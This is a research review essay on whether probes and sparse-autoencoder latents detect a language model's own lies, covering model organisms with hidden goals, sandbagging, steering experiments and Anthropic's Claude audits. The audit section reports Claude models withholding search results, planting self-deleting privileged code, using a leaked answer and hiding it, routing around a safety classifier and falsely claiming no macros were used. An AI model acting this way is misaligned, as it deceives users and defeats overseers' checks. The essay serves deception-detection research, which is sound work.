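The latent probe scored 0.31 on denials of hazardous knowledge, meaning that it gave the honest answer a higher deception score than the lie in 69% of pairs. The effect was much stronger in Mistral Small 3.1 24B, where probes on the raw activations scored 0.14 at an early layer and 0.13 at a later one. Moustafa and colleagues call this "anti-transfer" and conclude that the model represents direct fabrications and false denials of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways.

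A less dramatic explanation is that a probe trained on fabrications and exaggerations, which claim too much, may learn to flag bold claims. In the hazardous-knowledge test, the honest answer is bold ("Yes, I know how to do that") and the lie is a modest "No", so such a probe would rank them backwards without the model representing lies in two opposite ways. Another of the researchers' results fits this explanation. When they trained probes on one kind of deception at a time, those trained on omissions scored best on this test at both depths, and a false "I don't know" is closer to an omission than to a fabrication.

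Either way, the probe isn't detecting the model's own lies, because a probe or latent that detected them would score above 0.5 on all four sets without anyone reversing it.

### Which model told the test lies

Moustafa and colleagues don't report which models wrote the lies that Gemma 2 processed. Hollinsworth and colleagues, who reused the two harm-pressure sets, list the answering models as Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B. Gemma was therefore processing other models' answers on those sets, so there was no reason to expect a latent for its own lies to fire.

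The denials in the Gender Secret set are lies because researchers had fine-tuned the models that produced them to know the user's gender. Moustafa and colleagues describe no such training for Gemma 2, and a model without it can't tell from "I don't know your gender" whether the speaker knows. The probes trained within this set still reached 0.77 and 0.78, so they probably relied on differences in wording between the lies and the honest answers. Scores from probes trained within the other sets may be inflated in the same way. On the hazardous-knowledge test, for example, a probe could do well just by distinguishing "No" from "Yes".

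Off-policy text doesn't explain the scores below 0.5, though. Mistral wrote some of the harm-pressure answers, so its probes may have been tested partly on Mistral's own lies, yet they scored further below 0.5 than Gemma's probes.

The comparison therefore supports only the claim that a large dictionary preserves most of the information linear probes can use to separate these answers. No one has yet tested whether the dictionary preserves a signal of Gemma's own lies.

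### Lying on instruction and lying for a reason

Much of the training data for lie detectors comes from models told to lie, whereas a deployed model that deceives its users will usually do so without being told. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared spontaneous and instructed deception in Llama 3.1 70B. Every system prompt described a scenario and stated a fact, and the user then asked about that fact. In the instructed set, the prompt also told the model to be honest, to fabricate or to omit. In the spontaneous set, the prompt gave the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so, and another language model judged whether the answer was deceptive.

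Luikham found a direction for each kind of deception by subtracting the average activation on honest responses from the average on deceptive ones. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. At layer 35, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 for unrelated directions. The instructed and spontaneous directions therefore share a component, but a large part of each is specific to its setting.

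Probes trained on spontaneous deception worked better on instructed deception than the other way round:

| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| instructed | instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| spontaneous | instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| spontaneous | spontaneous | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| instructed | spontaneous | 0.893 | 0.918 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly classified, so guessing gives 0.5. The asymmetry was much larger when the probes also had to classify the type of deception. Probes trained on instructed examples identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, compared with 33% for guessing among three classes.

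Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them also detects the obvious ones. A simpler explanation is that a probe could score perfectly on the instructed set by detecting the instruction, since a response counted as deceptive whenever the prompt asked for deception. A probe can't use that shortcut on the spontaneous set, and whatever it uses instead is also present when the model follows an instruction to deceive.

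Probes could hardly predict spontaneous deception from the last token of the prompt, just before the model began to answer (balanced accuracy 0.530), but they reached 0.934 on the response tokens. A latent for the topic or the incentive should already be active at the end of the prompt, so neither is likely to account for most of the score. But the system prompt states the true fact, so a false answer contradicts text in the context (a contextual falsehood), and the probe may be detecting that contradiction. The omissions may contain no false statement, in which case an own-lie latent shouldn't fire on them.

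Luikham also found that detecting deception and controlling it worked best at different token positions. Directions taken from the last prompt token steered the model better than those from the response, although probes at that token detected almost no deception in the spontaneous set.

### Falsehoods in another model's text

A probe can score very high even if the model it reads tells no lies. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox, and put them under various kinds of pressure. A judge model then compared what each agent told the user with the record of what it had done. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of Gmail queries before deleting anything but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

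The researchers then fed transcripts like these to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained logistic probes on its layer-27 activations. The probe for falsification, an explicit claim that the record contradicts, scored 0.979 on 37 deceptive Gemini runs and 295 others.

GLM didn't write those reports, so the probe can't have detected GLM's own lies. It may have detected the contradiction between a tool's output and the agent's report, or a writing style associated with false reports. Zhang and colleagues label only what the agent visibly did and make no claim about its beliefs or intentions.

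Despite its high AUROC, the probe missed many falsifications when few false alarms were allowed. With the threshold set so that 1% of neutral turns raised a false alarm, it caught 7 of the 37 deceptive runs (18.9%). At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them.

This makes it hard to interpret any lie detector tested on contextual falsehoods. If a latent scored 0.98 on a model's false reports about its own tool calls, it might score just as well on someone else's false reports. Feeding the same transcripts to a second model, as Zhang and colleagues did, would be an easy way to check whether a probe needs the lying model's activations.

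### Training data that separates lies from their surroundings

Hollinsworth and colleagues built a dataset, FIBS, in which most of the usual shortcuts fail. Exactly half of its 163,016 transcripts end in a statement that the model believes to be false. About three quarters of all the transcripts come from existing datasets, with a follow-up question added, such as "Did you answer accurately?"

The first answer and the reply to the follow-up can each be honest or deceptive, which gives four combinations in similar numbers. For example, a model may lie and then admit it, or answer correctly and then falsely retract. Only the last reply determines the label, and a detector that assumed it was as honest as what came before would be right on only 52% of the dataset. In many rows, the reply is fixed text. "Yes, I was being straight with you" is true after an honest answer and false after a lie,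 so its wording alone can't be used to tell which it is.

Another part of the dataset pairs each type of instruction, to lie or to tell the truth, with both truthful and lying answers. A probe that detects only the instruction fails on this part.

The Among Us rows separate lying from role in the same way, with 1,616 statements each from lying impostors, truthful impostors, lying crewmates and truthful crewmates. A latent that fires on every impostor and no crewmate would therefore score exactly 0.5. A judge model compared each public statement with what the player knew, and the researchers dropped statements that misled without asserting anything false.

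Crewmates lie so rarely that the researchers had to generate every crewmate lie. They replayed the situation with an added instruction to assert a specific falsehood, then deleted the instruction from the transcript. They obtained 1,303 of the truthful impostor statements in a similar way. The replies also include the player's private reasoning. In one printed example, a crewmate writes that it could use the opportunity to mislead the others, then claims to have seen a player use a vent. A latent for deception as a topic might fire on that reasoning.

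FIBS consists almost entirely of contextual falsehoods, and other models wrote nearly all of it. A probe trained on it could therefore be another detector of visible contradictions. To rule that out, the researchers tested their probes on falsehoods that nobody could recognise from the transcript.

### The same denial from two models

In one of these tests, two model organisms denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them had it. The researchers removed the models' written reasoning, so the transcripts had the same structure and a reader could not tell which denial was false. Their best type of probe, a small transformer that takes in six layers and many tokens at once, separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. It caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the true denials.

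The tests within a single organism matter more because the two organisms have different weights. The lying organism was trained to promote the fictional cloud provider Bird Labs to enterprise customers. When an enterprise customer asked it about various hidden goals, the probe separated its false denials of the Bird Labs goal from its true denials of other goals with an AUROC of 99.7%.

The false and true denials there concern different goals, but the free tier provides a control. It uses the same questions with one line of the system prompt changed, and the organism has no goal to hide. The AUROC fell to 74.5%, so most of the signal depends on the organism having the goal it denies. The remaining signal above 50% may come from the topic of the question or from a trace of the goal that the free-tier persona retains.

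None of this rules out that the probe is responding to the model having a secret and being asked about it, rather than to the model lying about it. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the organism to confess when the user gives a password, and it did so in 99 of 100 attempts. Those confessions would make a good control because the secret and the question are the same but the answer is true, so a probe for the model's own lies should give them low scores.

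Results for the other seven organisms, which came from Cooney and colleagues, were less impressive:

- Four scored between 0.90 and 0.94.
- The two that secretly assume the user's gender scored 0.81 and 0.83.
- One that deliberately fails maths questions asked in English scored 0.63.

When the probe flagged at most 2% of honest answers, it caught a median of 40% of lies across the eight organisms. The researchers also asked each organism "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying that it had lied. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. Much of what the probe detects therefore also influences what the model is about to write.

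The probe does poorly on the maths organism, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues think that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when asked about it with no earlier context. When they put one of its deliberately wrong answers earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93, and they conclude that the probe works once the model holds the belief. But the wrong answer also adds evidence against the denial to the transcript, which makes an introspective falsehood more like the contextual ones the probe was trained on. The higher score could therefore come from the change in belief or from the added evidence.

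### Lies without a trained secret

Model organisms are artificial, so two of the other tests use ordinary models. In one, the answer-key test, the researchers use a hint to try to get a model to change its answer, then compare honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt. The transformer probe scored close to the maximum on Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion or more parameters.

Two details weaken what would otherwise be excellent evidence for an own-lie signal. The false answer is presumably the one the hint favours, so a probe could succeed by detecting whether the answer matches the hint. Also, the follow-up question was whether the model would have given the same answer without the answer key, which may draw out a representation of having used the hint, regardless of whether the model believes its answer.

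The other test asks models developed in China about politically sensitive subjects. Without being instructed to do either, they sometimes repeat official falsehoods and sometimes tell the truth. On all but the smallest model, every type of probe had an AUROC of at least 98%. However, each model's truthful answers came from between 2 and 22 of the 90 questions, so a probe could score well partly by recognising which questions the model tends to answer truthfully. The labels also come from a judge that assesses whether an answer is false, so the model may have believed some of the false answers.

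### The earlier failure

These results look better than those Cooney and colleagues reported a few months earlier for two kinds of activation probe. The first, which they call the Apollo probe, followed a 2025 design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and was trained on true and false statements under honest and deceptive prompts. The second, called Did-You-Lie, was applied to the model's answer when it was asked directly whether it had lied. Both probes did well on models prompted to lie and much worse on model organisms trained to keep a secret.

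| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy makes the failure look worse than it was. Its AUROC of 0.75 means that it scored a random lie above a random honest answer 75% of the time. The researchers had set its threshold on ordinary answers to everyday requests, and that threshold transferred badly.

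To test whether the fine-tuning or the behaviour itself caused the probes' poor results, Cooney and colleagues gave the gender organisms' instructions as a system prompt to models that hadn't been fine-tuned. The Apollo probe was still near chance, so fine-tuning wasn't what kept it from detecting this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its later drop. Fine-tuning may have moved the signal somewhere the probe didn't measure, or weakened the model's representation that it was lying.

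Hollinsworth and colleagues reran the comparison on the same seven kinds of organism. Their transformer probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, against 0.75 for Did-You-Lie. Linear probes trained on the same FIBS data, each reading one layer, had medians between 0.74 and 0.86 at the four deeper layers they tried. The more complex probe accounts for roughly half of the improvement over Did-You-Lie when compared with the linear probe at the best of these layers, and all of it when compared with the one at the worst.

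The comparison isn't entirely fair to the earlier work, because Cooney and colleagues averaged over two base models and Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the newer one. The 0.94 also comes from transcripts that included the organism's reasoning, which often mentions the secret. Still, the probes' median over the eight organisms was 0.91 when the researchers removed the reasoning and added a follow-up question. The earlier failure therefore had more to do with those probes and their training data than with a lack of signal in the models.

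### What this means for finding a single own-lie latent

The Bird Labs results are good evidence that at least one model's activations contain a signal that depends on whether the model's own denial is false. Nobody in these studies looked for that signal in sparse-autoencoder latents. Hollinsworth and colleagues used raw activations, and Moustafa and colleagues tested latents on lies that mostly, perhaps entirely, came from other models. Classifiers scored nearly the same on latents as on activations, so the signal would plausibly survive encoding. But a probe on 131,072 latents can add up thousands of weak contributions, so it could do well even if no single latent did better than chance.

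A latent is essentially a linear probe on one layer, with a threshold, that wasn't trained to detect lies, so the results for linear probes are a rough guide to how well a good latent could do. Linear probes had medians of 0.74 to 0.86 on hidden-goal denials, so even a latent pointing in a very useful direction would probably miss many lies. After a follow-up question, linear probes averaged over six layers had a median of 0.90 and separated the Bird Labs denials almost perfectly. The tokens after "Did you respond truthfully?" may therefore be a better place to look for an own-lie latent than the lie itself. A topic latent would probably fire on those tokens too, but it should fire equally after lies and honest answers.

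Luikham's cosines suggest how a latent could fire on one kind of lie and not on another. Suppose a latent's weights line up exactly with the direction for instructed fabrication and its threshold is 3.5. An honest answer gives a raw score of 1, and an instructed lie raises it by 4, to 5, so the latent fires. A spontaneous lie that moves the activation just as far, but in its own direction, raises the score by only 0.519 × 4 ≈ 2.1, to 3.1, so the latent's output is zero. The numbers other than the cosine are invented, but a researcher who identified such a latent by contrasting honest and dishonest instructions, as Golechha and Garriga-Alonso did, could find that it doesn't fire when the model lies spontaneously. The raw score before the threshold would still be higher for the spontaneous lie than for the honest answer.

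A latent can also score honest answers higher than lies when it is applied to a new kind of lie, as the probes did on denials of hazardous knowledge. Anyone who proposes a latent for a model's own lies should therefore test it on several kinds of lie, using the same sign for all of them.

Existing data would allow a much better test of the Llama latents. FIBS contains 4,827 replies written by Llama 3.3 70B, the model for which Goodfire trained its layer-50 dictionary, and Llama was one of the players in the Among Us rows. A researcher could test the latent "Acts of deception and dishonesty" on Llama's own statements in all four combinations of role and truthfulness, and train a linear probe on the same layer to show how much signal is available. If the latent's 0.851 came from the impostor role, its score for lying should fall to about 0.5.

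## What steering deception-labelled latents says about what they represent

The label "Acts of deception and dishonesty" also appears in research on whether language models claim to be conscious. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) steered a latent with that label in Llama 3.3 70B, along with other latents about deception and role-play. Steering changed what the model claimed about itself and how often it answered factual questions correctly. Berg et al. suggest that the latents may track honesty in general.

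Since steering failed to stop the lies in Secret Agenda and Among Us, this result looks like the best evidence so far that such latents are related to a model's own lies. But steering shows only that a push in a given direction changes the output. Steering a latent for deception as a topic could change how often a model lies, and steering a latent that tracks the model's lies perfectly could have no effect on them.

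### Llama's claims to be conscious

Berg and colleagues told Llama to "focus on any focus itself" and to keep feeding its output back into its input. After it replied, they asked whether it was subjectively conscious in that moment and told it to answer honestly. In each trial, they steered two to four randomly chosen deception and role-play latents together. They suppressed the latents by setting them between −0.6 and −0.4 on Goodfire's scale, and amplified them by setting them between 0.4 and 0.6.

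They then steered the same kinds of latents on TruthfulQA's 817 questions and on prompts requesting harmful content, where a judge model rated the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Measure | Latents suppressed | Latents amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be conscious, after the self-referential prompt | 96% | 16% |
| Claims of experience, after three control prompts | 0% | 0% |
| Truthful answers on TruthfulQA | 0.44 | 0.20 |
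| Toxicity rating | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| Political bias rating | 1.35 | 1.90 |
| Violence, sexual content and self-harm ratings | 1.00 to 1.05 | 1.00 to 1.10 |

Berg and colleagues argue that if Llama were role-playing when it claimed to be conscious, amplifying role-play latents should produce more such claims. Amplifying them instead produced fewer. Taken at face value, this implies that the model may be role-playing when it denies being conscious. Because the same latents also affected Llama's answers on TruthfulQA, Berg and colleagues suggest that the latents could load on a "domain-general honesty axis".

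Another possible explanation is that suppression merely loosens the model's safety training, which teaches many models to deny being conscious. Ratings for harmful content stayed near the minimum under suppression, which counts against this explanation. However, amplification doubled the toxicity rating, so the latents affect more than honesty.

The results from the control prompts are harder to fit with a general honesty axis. Even with the latents suppressed, Llama never claimed any experience after writing about the Roman Empire or about consciousness as a concept, or when asked with no earlier prompt. If its denials were lies and suppression prevented lying, it should have claimed experience in some of these cases too. The honesty reading requires Llama to represent itself as conscious only after the self-referential prompt.

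### The missing comparisons

Berg and colleagues don't report how often Llama claimed to be conscious without steering in the experiment on sets of latents. They also steered single latents across a range that includes zero, but the text gives no rate at that point either. Without an unsteered rate, it's unclear whether suppression, amplification or both had an effect. If unsteered Llama claimed to be conscious in 95% of trials, amplification caused the denials and suppression had almost no effect, whereas a rate of 15% would mean that suppression caused the whole difference between the two conditions.

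A high unsteered rate is plausible, because GPT, Claude and Gemini models reported experience in 66% to 100% of unsteered trials when given the same self-referential prompt followed by a slightly different question. The same problem affects TruthfulQA. If Llama scored 0.60 unsteered, both kinds of steering made it less accurate, and "suppression increases truthfulness" would be the wrong description.

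The experiment also lacks unrelated latents for comparison. This matters because in *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?*, steering a latent for probability word problems recovered about as much lost accuracy on the same model as steering one for misrepresenting one's abilities. At a strength of −0.5, within the range that Berg and colleagues used, the two latents recovered 9.1% and 8.8% of the lost accuracy, respectively. A latent labelled as emphasising accuracy and truthfulness had no significant effect at any strength. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) cites a broader finding by Korznikov and colleagues that dictionaries of random features did about as well as trained ones on several tests, including edits to a model's behaviour.

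Random directions alone wouldn't be an adequate control. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three latents of a small Qwen model together. In 7 of 72 replies, the model filled recipes and other instructions with placeholder words. It did this in only 6 of 2,400 replies when steered with random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount, and in none when any one of the three latents was suppressed alone at the same setting. Berg and colleagues steered latents in sets, so the fairest comparison would be with sets of unrelated latents from the same dictionary.

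Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also produced an effect much like the one on Llama's claims by steering a latent whose label has nothing to do with deception. Without steering, the Qwen model gave an AI disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers about its identity. When they raised a latent labelled "AI self-disclaimer", the model replaced the disclaimers with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those samples were fully coherent. So a change in style can make a model stop disclaiming an inner life, and the label doesn't predict whether raising the latent will increase or reduce disclaimers.

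Some of Llama's replies suggest that steering changed the topic. With the latents amplified, it called itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness" and described its words as a fabrication. A latent for deception as a topic should add talk of illusion and fabrication to a text. One of the role-play latents is labelled "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature", and amplifying it could plausibly make a model talk about being artificial. But a change of topic is an incomplete explanation, because a model steered towards the topic of deception could just as well have claimed to be conscious.

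Secret Agenda gives another reason to doubt the honesty axis. Berg and colleagues list "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" among the latents whose suppression led Llama to claim consciousness. But Llama lied in the game whether DeLeeuw and colleagues suppressed or amplified a latent with that label. Steering a latent for honesty in general should have had some effect on that lying. However, DeLeeuw and colleagues used settings of −1 and +1, which are outside the range that Berg and colleagues consider stable, so a test at 0.5 would be fairer.

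### Whether a wrong answer is a lie

Berg and colleagues asked a judge model to mark each TruthfulQA answer as either "truthful" or "deceptive", so every wrong answer counted as deception, even an honest mistake. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, which a model trained on human text may have absorbed. Amplifying the latents could have made Llama say things it represented as false, but it could also have made Llama represent a misconception as true or disrupted its recall.

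An experimenter could separate these cases by keeping only the questions that unsteered Llama answers correctly every time, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did in their answer-key test. If steering then produces a wrong answer, a probe for truth could estimate whether the model still represents the right one. If it does, the wrong answer would be a knowing falsehood. If the model's belief has changed, steering would have misled the model rather than made it lie.

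The same distinction matters for the claims of consciousness and is central to the closest published reply, Kaiser and Enderby's *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models* (2026). They trained probes on yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. In some of the training data, they told the model to say "yes" or "no" regardless of the truth, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by predicting the output. They asked several models 51 general questions about sentience. When a question asked whether Llama 3.1 70B was sentient, the model gave "yes" an average probability of 0.22, and the probe estimated a 0.20 probability that the model believed the answer was "yes". These figures are close, so they give no sign that the denials were lies.

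They also tried a self-referential prompt like the one Berg and colleagues used. Llama's probability of saying "yes" rose to 0.45, while the probe's estimate rose only to 0.22. But the probe seems unreliable under this prompt. Its estimate that Llama believes *humans* are sentient fell from 0.98 to 0.54, and the model is unlikely to have become that unsure. If the probe were reliable here, the results would suggest that the claims of sentience are less truthful than the denials, the opposite of what Berg and colleagues propose.

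Kaiser and Enderby suggest that the two studies might be compatible, because suppressing the latents may make Llama believe that it is sentient rather than make it stop lying about it. They recommend running probes on a steered model to test this. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published that experiment or a direct replication of the steering.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, discusses a possibility that Berg and colleagues concede. A model might copy how people describe themselves without representing this as a performance, and latents for deception would then play no part in its claims. In Šekrst's own experiments, such answers changed easily. A small chat model, OLMo 2 1B, denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question. It claimed to be conscious in 9 of 25 replies when asked for one word with no hedging, and in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its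 guidelines and answer plainly. If a formatting instruction can reverse an answer, steering may reverse it for reasons unrelated to honesty. But a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B may be more stable.

### Making Qwen reveal a secret word

The Qwen3-4B study by Lim and colleagues has a clearer outcome, because a reply either contains the secret word or doesn't. Their transcoders differ from sparse autoencoders in what they reconstruct. Where an autoencoder rebuilds the activation that it reads, a transcoder reads the input x to a layer's MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token separately, and predicts what the MLP will output:

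b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … ≈ MLP(x)

As before, f₁ and f₂ are the latents' strengths, and d₁ and d₂ are their directions. An autoencoder latent describes something present in the activation, while a transcoder latent describes a step in the computation. One set of the transcoder latent's weights determines what it responds to, and another determines what it adds.

Lim and colleagues use a system prompt that tells Qwen to keep a word hidden, and they count any reply that withholds the word as deceptive, even a polite refusal. To find latents, they started from words in the prompt such as "hidden", "private" and "confidential" and traced how latents influenced one another from there to the answer. They picked out latents about secrecy, concealment or negation, steered them, and kept those that flipped a reply.

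The search produced 112 latents. Only two have labels containing the word "deception", while dozens are labelled simply "secret" or "hiding". The search started from the words of the instruction, so it was bound to find latents that respond to those words.

Lowering the ten most common latents made Qwen reveal the word every time. If these latents represent secrecy as a topic, lowering them could have this effect by weakening the instruction to keep the word hidden. Suppose that Qwen represents "it needs to stay hidden" partly through latents about hiding. If an experimenter cancels those latents' contribution, later layers receive something closer to a prompt containing a word and a request to repeat it. A helpful assistant would then repeat the word. This explanation doesn't require Qwen to represent its earlier refusal as deceptive.

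The steering was also much stronger than switching the latents off. It changed a latent's strength from x to x − 5x, so a latent at 3 went to −12. Latents never have negative strengths on their own, so this edit may insert something like the opposite of secrecy instead of just removing secrecy.

Raising the latents to six times their original strength turned half of the secretive replies into disclosures. If the latents controlled a decision to deceive, this should have made disclosure less likely. General damage to the text doesn't fully explain the result, because Qwen still had to produce the right string of characters. Perhaps emphasising the secret very strongly made the model more likely to write about it. Lim and colleagues tried only one strength, so it isn't clear whether a smaller increase would have made Qwen more secretive.

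Lim and colleagues used steering both to choose the latents on their list and to measure the success rate, and they describe only one set of 100 prompts, so the success rate is less informative than it looks. Their comparison of the top ten latents with groups of ten from the rest of the list also favours the top ten, because their steering formula has no effect on inactive latents. The top ten were active on between 55 and 95 of the 100 prompts and the others generally on fewer, so steering the comparison groups often changed fewer latents. A better test would choose latents on one set of prompts, steer them on another, and compare them with unrelated latents that are active equally often.

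### Changing a lie and tracking it

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, show how much the effects of steering can differ from what a model does on its own. They studied a Gemma 2 2B latent that fires more on names unfamiliar to the model. When they steered this latent strongly, Gemma declined to answer 79% of questions about unfamiliar people, films and the like, up from 33%. But when they set the latent to a high value that it also reaches on ordinary text, the share it declined rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

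They propose swapping naturally occurring values between matched prompts. For lies, an experimenter would take the latent's strength from a run in which the model lies and copy it into a matched run in which the model is honest. The result is the share of the natural difference in lying that the latent can reproduce:

share = (lying rate after copying − lying rate before copying) / (lying rate in the lying runs − lying rate in the honest runs)

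A value of 1 would mean that copying the latent makes the model lie as often as it does in the lying runs. The value for the Gemma latent was 0.12, and copying values the other way removed 0.07 of the difference. Neither result was clearly different from zero. The effects that Berg and colleagues and Lim and colleagues observed may likewise appear only at strengths the model never reaches by itself.

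Even a latent that passes this test might not track lies. A latent for an instruction to deceive would probably pass, since copying it into an honest run could act like adding the instruction, but it would also fire when the model disobeyed and told the truth. Similarly, Luikham found that the directions that steered best came from a token where probes detected almost nothing. The steering reduced spontaneous fabrications by much more than a random direction did, so noise doesn't explain the effect, though the comparison covered a small number of scenarios.

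A latent can also track something without controlling it. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, a single latent separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814, but steering it had no effect on how well the model's refusals matched what it knew. An own-lie latent could behave the same way if the model decides to lie earlier and the latent only registers the mismatch between the model's belief and its words. Removing the latent would then not prevent the lie. Removal might also have little effect if other parts of the model carry the same information. Che and Li found a direction in Llama 3.1 8B for which copying its natural value into another prompt reproduced 89% of the difference in how often the model declined to answer, but removing the direction eliminated only 7% of that difference.

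The failed steering in Secret Agenda and Among Us doesn't rule out a latent for the model's own lies, and the successful steering by Berg and colleagues doesn't identify one. The missing evidence is how strongly the latents they steered fire without steering. If Llama's denials of consciousness are lies and these latents track its lies, the latents should be active when it denies being conscious and much weaker when it claims to be.

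## Deception latents in audits of Claude models

Anthropic reads deception latents in its Claude models during safety audits, mostly without steering them. Its work on such latents dates back to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which described dictionaries of up to 34 million latents for a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Some of these latents fired on text about lying, secrecy or manipulation. The researchers warned against concluding much from the existence of these latents, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and lying are different. They had also trained the dictionaries on ordinary text without conversations between a user and an assistant.

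Anthropic's later audits come closer to testing for actual lies, because they include readings taken while Claude misled somebody or withheld something. Anthropic publishes these audits in system cards, its reports on a new model's abilities and safety tests. In most cases nobody had told Claude to deceive, so its behavior is more realistic than in a hidden-role game. But the audits rarely include an honest transcript for comparison.

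### Search results that Claude left out

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a test of an early snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Another language model played both the user and a web search tool, and the system prompt told Claude that the user would not see the search results. Claude chose to search for news about interpretability research, and the other model returned simulated results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team amid a scandal. Without mentioning any of this, Claude told the user that the field was progressing in interesting ways and summarised what it already knew.

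The researchers then read the snapshot's activations with a dictionary of about 3 million latents, interpreting each latent from the text that activated it most strongly. A latent for prompt injection (text planted in a tool's output to hijack the model) fired on the search results. Latents for ignoring prompt injections and for "holding back one's true thoughts" were active just before the reply, and a "fake explanations" latent fired as the reply continued. Anthropic concludes that the model interpreted the results as an attack and represented its silence about them as concealment or deception.

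Claude's reply doesn't discuss hiding anything, so written reasoning about concealment can't explain these readings. The subject matter might explain them, since the planted news mentions an anonymous source and a leaked recording. However, the researchers saw the same pattern in several transcripts from a random sample of training, including one where the model silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals, which has nothing to do with secrets.

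The "holding back" latent therefore seems to track withholding rather than lying. If Claude thought the news was fake, it may have believed everything it said about interpretability. It still misled the user about what the search had returned, much as Mary misled John with a true statement about Valentino's illness. The "fake explanations" latent sounds closer to a latent for Claude's own lies, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it also activates when Claude gives a genuine explanation.

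Anthropic also does not report steering these latents or measuring them in a matched transcript where Claude told the user about the planted text. It had the model continue the search transcript in voices other than the assistant's. In 12 of the 30 analyses it wrote this way, the model said that the omission could count as uncooperative or deceptive. The model can evidently identify the problem when it analyses the transcript, but it may not have done so while replying.

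### Training transcripts flagged by latents

For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic used latents to search training transcripts for misconduct. An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting texts for concepts such as deception and cheating, and used them to identify latents for each concept. The researchers added latents they had noticed during earlier investigations. They took each latent's highest activation in a transcript and flagged the transcript if that value was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set.

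Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The pipeline discarded groups in which a latent had fired for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading about the concept or writing a story in which a character invoked it. The researchers reviewed the most concerning of the remaining groups by hand. This filter would be mostly unnecessary if the latents fired only on the model's own misconduct, so at least some of them evidently respond to topics as well.

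The published examples of flagged transcripts show misconduct but no clear lies. In one, a "strategic manipulation" latent fired while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would be used to grade it. In another, latents for stealthy investigation and bypassing security fired while the model found a way to run commands that its tools didn't provide.

Anthropic also examined two cover-ups by earlier versions of the model, both from its staff's coding sessions. In the first, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it planted code in a configuration file that would run with greater privileges. It designed the code to delete itself and said in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. A latent for concealed or deceptive actions fired on the configuration line that activated the exploit, and latents for strategic manipulation fired during the clean-up.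 But the model had already written that its approach was "sneaky", so the latents could have been responding to that description. The comment about file comparisons, which Anthropic calls technically plausible, is the statement most likely to be false, but Anthropic reports the deception latent firing on a different line.

In the second case, the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer by accident. It then submitted that answer without disclosing the leak and widened its confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. No concerning latents were active when it wrote the search. Once the answer appeared, latents for cheating and for possessing privileged information activated strongly.

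That contrast within one transcript is useful, but the model's text changed along with its conduct. Latents for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation fired as the model wrote that the interval should be "tight but not implausibly tight". A latent for deception as a topic could fire on this text because it is written reasoning about concealment.

Other latents that fired in this transcript count against an own-lie interpretation. When the model reasoned that its actions had been unintentional, latents for rationalising theft and "just following orders" fired. Anthropic interprets this as the model regarding its explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse. But the explanation was probably true about the search, because Anthropic infers from the earlier lack of concerning latents that the search was an accident. These latents may therefore track making excuses, whether or not the excuses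 are true.

In another case, a safety classifier had stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model left a place for the setting and wrote a comment telling the user to add it at launch. Secrecy and evasion latents fired on the comment even though it didn't mention concealment, so they weren't simply responding to its words. But the comment was open about what the user should do, and the model wasn't lying. Anthropic interprets the latents as tracking the attempt to get around a check, but not as showing that the model thought this was wrong.

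Anthropic reports no latent readings for the clearest false statement in these cases. The model had to complete a task without macros, used them anyway, and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. Anthropic's evidence that the model knew this was a trick comes from an *activation verbalizer*, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. Anthropic warns that these descriptions can include made-up details.

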